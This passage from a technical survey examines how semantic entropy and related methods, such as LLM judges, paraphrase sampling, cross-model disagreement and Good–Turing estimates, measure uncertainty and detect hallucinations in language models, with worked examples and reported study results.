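*Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the false-match rate vary, since a judge is more likely to confuse similar meanings. The table compares the results for three possible meanings. Its last column shows roughly how many answers are needed before the worst-case error can start to fall when $\Delta$ is 0.01, again ignoring constant factors.

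| Judge | Order of the worst-case squared error | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy for every meaning | $(n^3\Delta^4)^{-1/2}$ | 460 |
| False-match rate depends on the pair | $(n^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 or 1,600 |
| Accuracy depends on the meaning | $(n^5\Delta^8)^{-1/5}$ | 1,600 |

The middle row has two values because some of these judges also give identical averages on two distributions with different entropies, for groups of up to four answers. About three quarters of a random sample of such judges had this problem.

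### Which assumptions real judges break

Ordinary entailment judges are much better than the weak judges in these theorems. A judge that matches 89% of paraphrases and 5% of other pairs has a $\Delta$ of 0.84, while $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.32 for ten answers, so the sample sizes above do not apply to such a judge. Yu and Liu's upper bound on the error for uniform judges also covers stronger ones, but it includes an unspecified constant and requires at least $2K$ answers, so with ten answers it covers at most five meanings. The user must also supply $K$, and ten answers are often too few to determine it, even with perfect grouping.

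The theorems assume that, given the meanings, each verdict is independent of the others, but the Canberra example suggests otherwise. A judge that fails to match a long answer to one short answer will probably fail to match it to the others too, so averaging the verdicts does not remove the error. Adding judges may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

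Error rates are also hard to know in advance, because rates measured with one judge and prompt may not apply to another. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same judge model can give different verdicts when the prompt changes. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, one judge was too strict in 64% of its errors, and another was too lenient in 77% of its errors. Both papers concern judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but judges that compare answers for meaning may have similar problems.

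### The number of meanings depends on the question

Two different groupings of the same answers can both be correct, depending on the question. Suppose a model answers "London" seven times and "a city in England" three times. If the question asks for a country, all ten answers point to England and the entropy is zero. If it asks for a city, the two-way test gives two classes, because "London" implies "a city in England" but not the reverse, and the plug-in entropy is 0.61 nats. A judge that sees only the answers cannot determine which grouping is right.

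Grouping answers that are merely compatible does not solve this problem, because it does not sort them into separate classes. "A city in England" is compatible with both "London" and "Manchester", which are incompatible with each other. Evidential semantic entropy avoids this by treating the vague answer as a set of possibilities. Liu notes that users can define equivalence to suit their needs, as long as the definition sorts the answers into separate classes.

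The ten years can also be grouped at several levels of detail.

| Classes | Counts | Estimated unseen mass | Estimated number of meanings | Plug-in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.09 |
| Decades | 9, 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| Centuries | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three groupings are correct. The question "In what year did it happen?" calls for the first, but "When did it happen?" doesn't specify a grouping, and the number of meanings is undefined until someone chooses one. Even a detailed grouping rule may leave hard cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses entailment questions labelled by 100 people, some of which had labels split almost evenly between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction".

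## Correct answers the model would rarely or never produce

Even a perfect open-set estimate would describe only the answers a model produces for a particular wording of a question, not whether those answers are true.

### One confident error and fifty correct answers

Suppose an event took place in 1874, but a model asked for the year answers 1847 about 99% of the time, 1848 nearly all the rest, and 1874 once in a hundred thousand runs. When asked to name a piece by Beethoven, the same model chooses evenly among fifty of his works.

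| | Year of the event | Piece by Beethoven |
|---|---|---|
| True entropy (nats) | 0.056 | 3.91 |
| Average unseen mass after ten answers | 0.009 | 0.82 |
| Chance that an answer is wrong | 99.999% | 0% |

A detector based on a perfect open-set estimate would flag the Beethoven question but not the one about the year. Count-based corrections tend to widen the gap between their scores, because they raise the Beethoven score and usually leave the score for the year at zero.

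### When varied answers are all acceptable

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, study questions with several valid answers, such as "What is a date?", which could be about a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. They imagine one model that gives a different acceptable meaning each time, and another whose answers are just as varied but partly wrong. Semantic entropy gives both models the maximum score. It gives a low score to a third imaginary model that nearly always repeats the same nonsense.

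They propose asking a judge whether each sampled answer is adequate, meaning acceptable under some reasonable reading of the question. Their score, PROBAR, is the share of adequate answers:

$$\text{PROBAR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(y_i),$$

where $a(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge accepts answer $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. This share needs no correction for unseen meanings. With an accurate judge, its average over many samples equals the total probability of adequate answers, including those that a given sample missed. Ten different works by Beethoven would score 1, and ten answers of 1847 would score 0.

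Ilia and Aziz tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per prompt. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, and predicting the next word of a text. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison. One exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. The models' answers to AmbigQA questions differed mostly in wording, so the dataset was a weak test of diversity among valid answers.

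For fifty ambiguous questions about passages, Ilia and Aziz also grouped the answers by hand. Semantic entropy with these groups still did worse than PROBAR with an automatic judge, so grouping errors cannot explain the difference. PROBAR also did better on unambiguous questions, which they attribute to its ability to catch confident errors.

The judge can catch such errors because it has information that the sample lacks. For the passage questions, it could read the passage, and it was a newer model than the ones it judged. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judge's own ability. PROBAR also needs a suitable judge for each task, and Ilia and Aziz did not check the AmbigQA judge directly against human labels.

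### How often models repeat the same false answer

OATML warns that semantic entropy will not catch false facts or faulty reasoning that a model learned in training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how common confident errors are in five base models, which have only learned to predict text, and in versions tuned to follow instructions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

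On 22,267 factual questions, each base model made 38 to 104 confident errors, while each tuned version made 560 to 2,061. The chat format explains only part of this increase. When given the same plain prompts as the base models, the tuned versions in three model families still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

Huang and colleagues then sampled ten more answers to each question with a confident error. In the tuned models, 68.4% of these errors were rigid, with the same false name recurring. They report that semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

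The confident errors alone cannot explain an AUROC as low as 0.51, because they made up only about 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers. Even if they made up 16% and 68% of them had zero entropy, the limit derived earlier, $1-a/2$, would still allow an AUROC of about 0.94. Either the models also agreed on many less confident errors, or the 0.51 covers a narrower set of answers. It is also much lower than the mean of 0.767 that Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found for older instruction-tuned models.

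Agreement among samples still carries some information about correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the rank correlation between how strongly a model's samples agreed and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model and question set, but never above 0.6.

### Asking the same question in other words

A model that repeatedly gives a wrong answer to one wording of a question may answer another wording correctly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used this to separate facts that a model can produce from facts that it apparently can't. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without giving the models access to documents or search.

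For each question, they generated 30 paraphrases and checked that none gave away the answer. They combined these with three instructions asking for a short answer and five sampling settings, for up to 450 combinations per question. In a second version of the test, they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They then sorted the questions that the model had got wrong in their original wording:

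- An error is reachable if any combination produces the correct answer.
- It is uncertain if none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once.
- It is unreachable if the model confidently gives wrong answers every time.

(Kim and colleagues call unreachable errors "confabulations", whereas OATML uses that word for answers that change from run to run.)

The table shows the share of wrong answers in each group, using ten paraphrases.

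| Instructions | Reachable | Unreachable | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| "I don't know" also invited | 64% | 4% | 32% |

So most of the errors were reachable, and the invitation to express uncertainty turned most of the unreachable errors into uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues selected and filtered the questions, so these shares may differ in ordinary use.

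For the median reachable question, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%. On average, paraphrasing barely changed the probability of the correct answer, which suggests that the paraphrases were not leaking hints.

Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). An error leaves the unreachable group if any added paraphrase produces a correct answer. More paraphrases can therefore shrink the group but not enlarge it, so Kim and colleagues treat its size as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

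Counting a fact as reachable after a single correct answer is a weakness, because that answer could be a lucky guess. If a model guessed correctly 1% of the time, 150 independent attempts would include at least one correct guess 78% of the time, and 450 attempts would do so 99% of the time. The median figures of 13% and 17% suggest that luck does not explain most reachable cases, but it could explain some of those with very few correct answers.

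The groups also differed in how easily existing methods could fix the errors. With the short-answer labels, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the reachable errors they detected, but only 4% of the unreachable ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of unreachable errors.

### What one wording can miss

Suppose a model always gives the correct year for 15% of the wordings of a question and the same wrong year for the rest. Sampling one random wording ten times has a 15% chance of producing the correct year. Sampling ten random wordings once each raises that chance to 80%. The entropy of the answers is zero for any single wording, but 0.42 nats when pooled across wordings.

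Real models fall between this extreme and one where wording makes no difference. Kim and colleagues found that Llama gave identical text only 34% of the time across sampling runs, while its labels agreed 85% of the time. Resampling therefore changed the wording of its answers more than it changed whether the model could produce a fact.

Even a perfect estimate of the unseen mass for one wording of a question does not indicate the unseen mass for another. Azizi's prediction sets used several wordings and still often lacked a correct answer.

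In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeatedly sampling answers to a single wording of a question would produce a correct one. They drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. If a correct answer is absent from 1,000 independent draws, its probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so ten draws would include it at most 3% of the time.

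The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. They then added the known correct answer to the candidates. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

This suggests that the model contained some information about the correct answer that hardly affected what it wrote. The classifier had learned from about 2,000 other questions with known answers, so the ranking did not come from the model alone. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, and the model might have produced some of these answers with a different wording.

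### Changing the weights or the model

Altering the model slightly can also expose alternative answers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds bounded random noise to some of a model's weights and samples answers from the altered versions. The answers varied more when the model was hallucinating. Combining this variation with the variation from ordinary sampling detected errors better than using either alone.

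Different models can vary more than noisy copies of one model, because their developers used different data and training methods. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of several others. Let $s_{own}$ be the average similarity among the model's own answers, and $s_{other}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models. Their total score adds the model's disagreement with itself to its extra disagreement with the others:

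$$(1-s_{own}) + (s_{own}-s_{other}) = 1-s_{other}.$$

The first term is zero if a model always answers 1847. If none of the other models answers 1847, $s_{other}$ is also zero and the total score is 1. Since $s_{own}$ cancels, the total depends only on how much the model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

On SimpleQA, measuring only a model's disagreement with itself gave an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The total score raised these to 0.70 and 0.58. The main tests used five smaller models and compared two answers from each with ten answers from one, so that the number of answers was equal. The average gain on HotpotQA was 0.15.

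Disagreement between models helped most when a question had one correct answer and the models that got it right worded it similarly. In summarization, where many outputs are acceptable, the models' outputs often differed without being wrong. Models trained on similar data may also give the same wrong answer, which makes their agreement misleading.

A second model can also assess an answer without generating an answer of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model, and treats a very improbable answer as a likely error. The method requires token probabilities only from the second model.

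None of these methods estimates the original model's unseen mass. If a second model produces 1874, that is evidence that 1847 may be wrong, but the original model may still almost never produce 1874.

### Good–Turing applied to training data

Kalai and colleagues use singletons to study the distribution of facts in a model's training data. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a base model can only guess a birthday that its training data never states. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often a new question will be about a fact that never appeared, just as singletons among sampled answers estimate the unseen mass.

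Let $N$ be the number of training examples, each consisting of a prompt and a response, and $S$ the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". Let $E$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt. With at least 99% probability, the base model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{S}{N} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

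The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It takes the responses to which the model assigns a probability above $1/E$ and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small.

The theorem also assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen uniformly at random, independently of the answers to other prompts. It assumes that the training data contains no errors and that its prompts come from the same distribution as the questions the model later receives.

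For birthdays, $E$ is 364. Suppose 20% of the training examples are singletons and $\delta$ is zero. With a hundred million examples, the error rate is at least 18%. With a million, the lower bound falls to 8%, and with ten thousand it is negative, so it doesn't constrain the error rate. Kalai and colleagues' simpler statement, that a 20% singleton rate implies errors on at least 20% of birthdays, leaves out these correction terms.

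A poorly calibrated model can avoid the errors that the bound would otherwise require. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large if the training data usually contains answers. The result therefore does not imply that a model must keep making these errors after further training.

### Estimating how many theorems a model can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimate how many correct items a model could name beyond those it has already given. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

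1. Ask the model many times for items of a certain kind, such as theorems.
2. Check each answer against outside sources and discard any that are invalid.
3. Group different names for the same item.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use these counts to predict how many new items would appear in further answers.

For the last step, they use a smoothed version of Good–Turing. If $f_s$ items appeared exactly $s$ times, the number of new items expected in a further sample $t$ times as large is

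$$\hat N_{new} = \sum_{s=1}^{J} h_s f_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\,P\!\left(B \ge s\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of successes in $J$ trials, each with probability $1/(t+1)$. The weights $h_s$ alternate in sign, and the binomial probability shrinks the later ones, which would otherwise make the estimate unstable. For the ten years, with $t=1$ and $J=2$, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25. Two singletons and one year seen twice then predict $1.5-0.25=1.25$ new years in the next ten answers.

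Li and colleagues asked each model for theorems 30,000 times, usually 20 at a time, and checked the answers against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki. They then extrapolated to a hundred times as many answers. Under their stricter rule, which required the word "theorem" in the name, accounting for unseen theorems reversed the ranking of two OpenAI models.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
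|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |

When the researchers hid part of the data, the method predicted the number of new theorems accurately. But these tests extrapolated to at most three times as many answers, while the totals were based on extrapolating to a hundred times as many. The theorems in a single list are also unlikely to be independent draws, because a model normally avoids repeating itself. The totals also depend on the prompt, since clearer instructions and longer lists increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total.

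### Why the three estimates are not interchangeable

The same statistics describe something different in each case because the sample is different.

| Use | What is in the sample | What is unseen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set estimate | A model's answers to one question | Other meanings it could give, right or wrong | A probability |
| Kalai and colleagues | Facts in the training data | Facts absent from the training data | A lower limit on the average error rate |
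| Li and colleagues | Verified items that a model has named | Other valid items that it could name | A number of items |

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. All three answers were singletons, so Good–Turing would estimate the unseen mass for this question at 1. If the model had given the same wrong date three times, the estimate would have been 0, even with the same training data. The singleton rate for all birthdays in the training data also does not determine whether the model is right about this one.

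The number of correct answers a model has not yet produced doesn't show how likely it is to produce one next. KnowSum estimates that GPT-4o had not yet named about 41% of the theorems it could name. But if the model supplied all 600,000 theorems requested, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that its next answer is a new valid theorem would be only about 0.1%, even if each of the 702 valid theorems had appeared only once.
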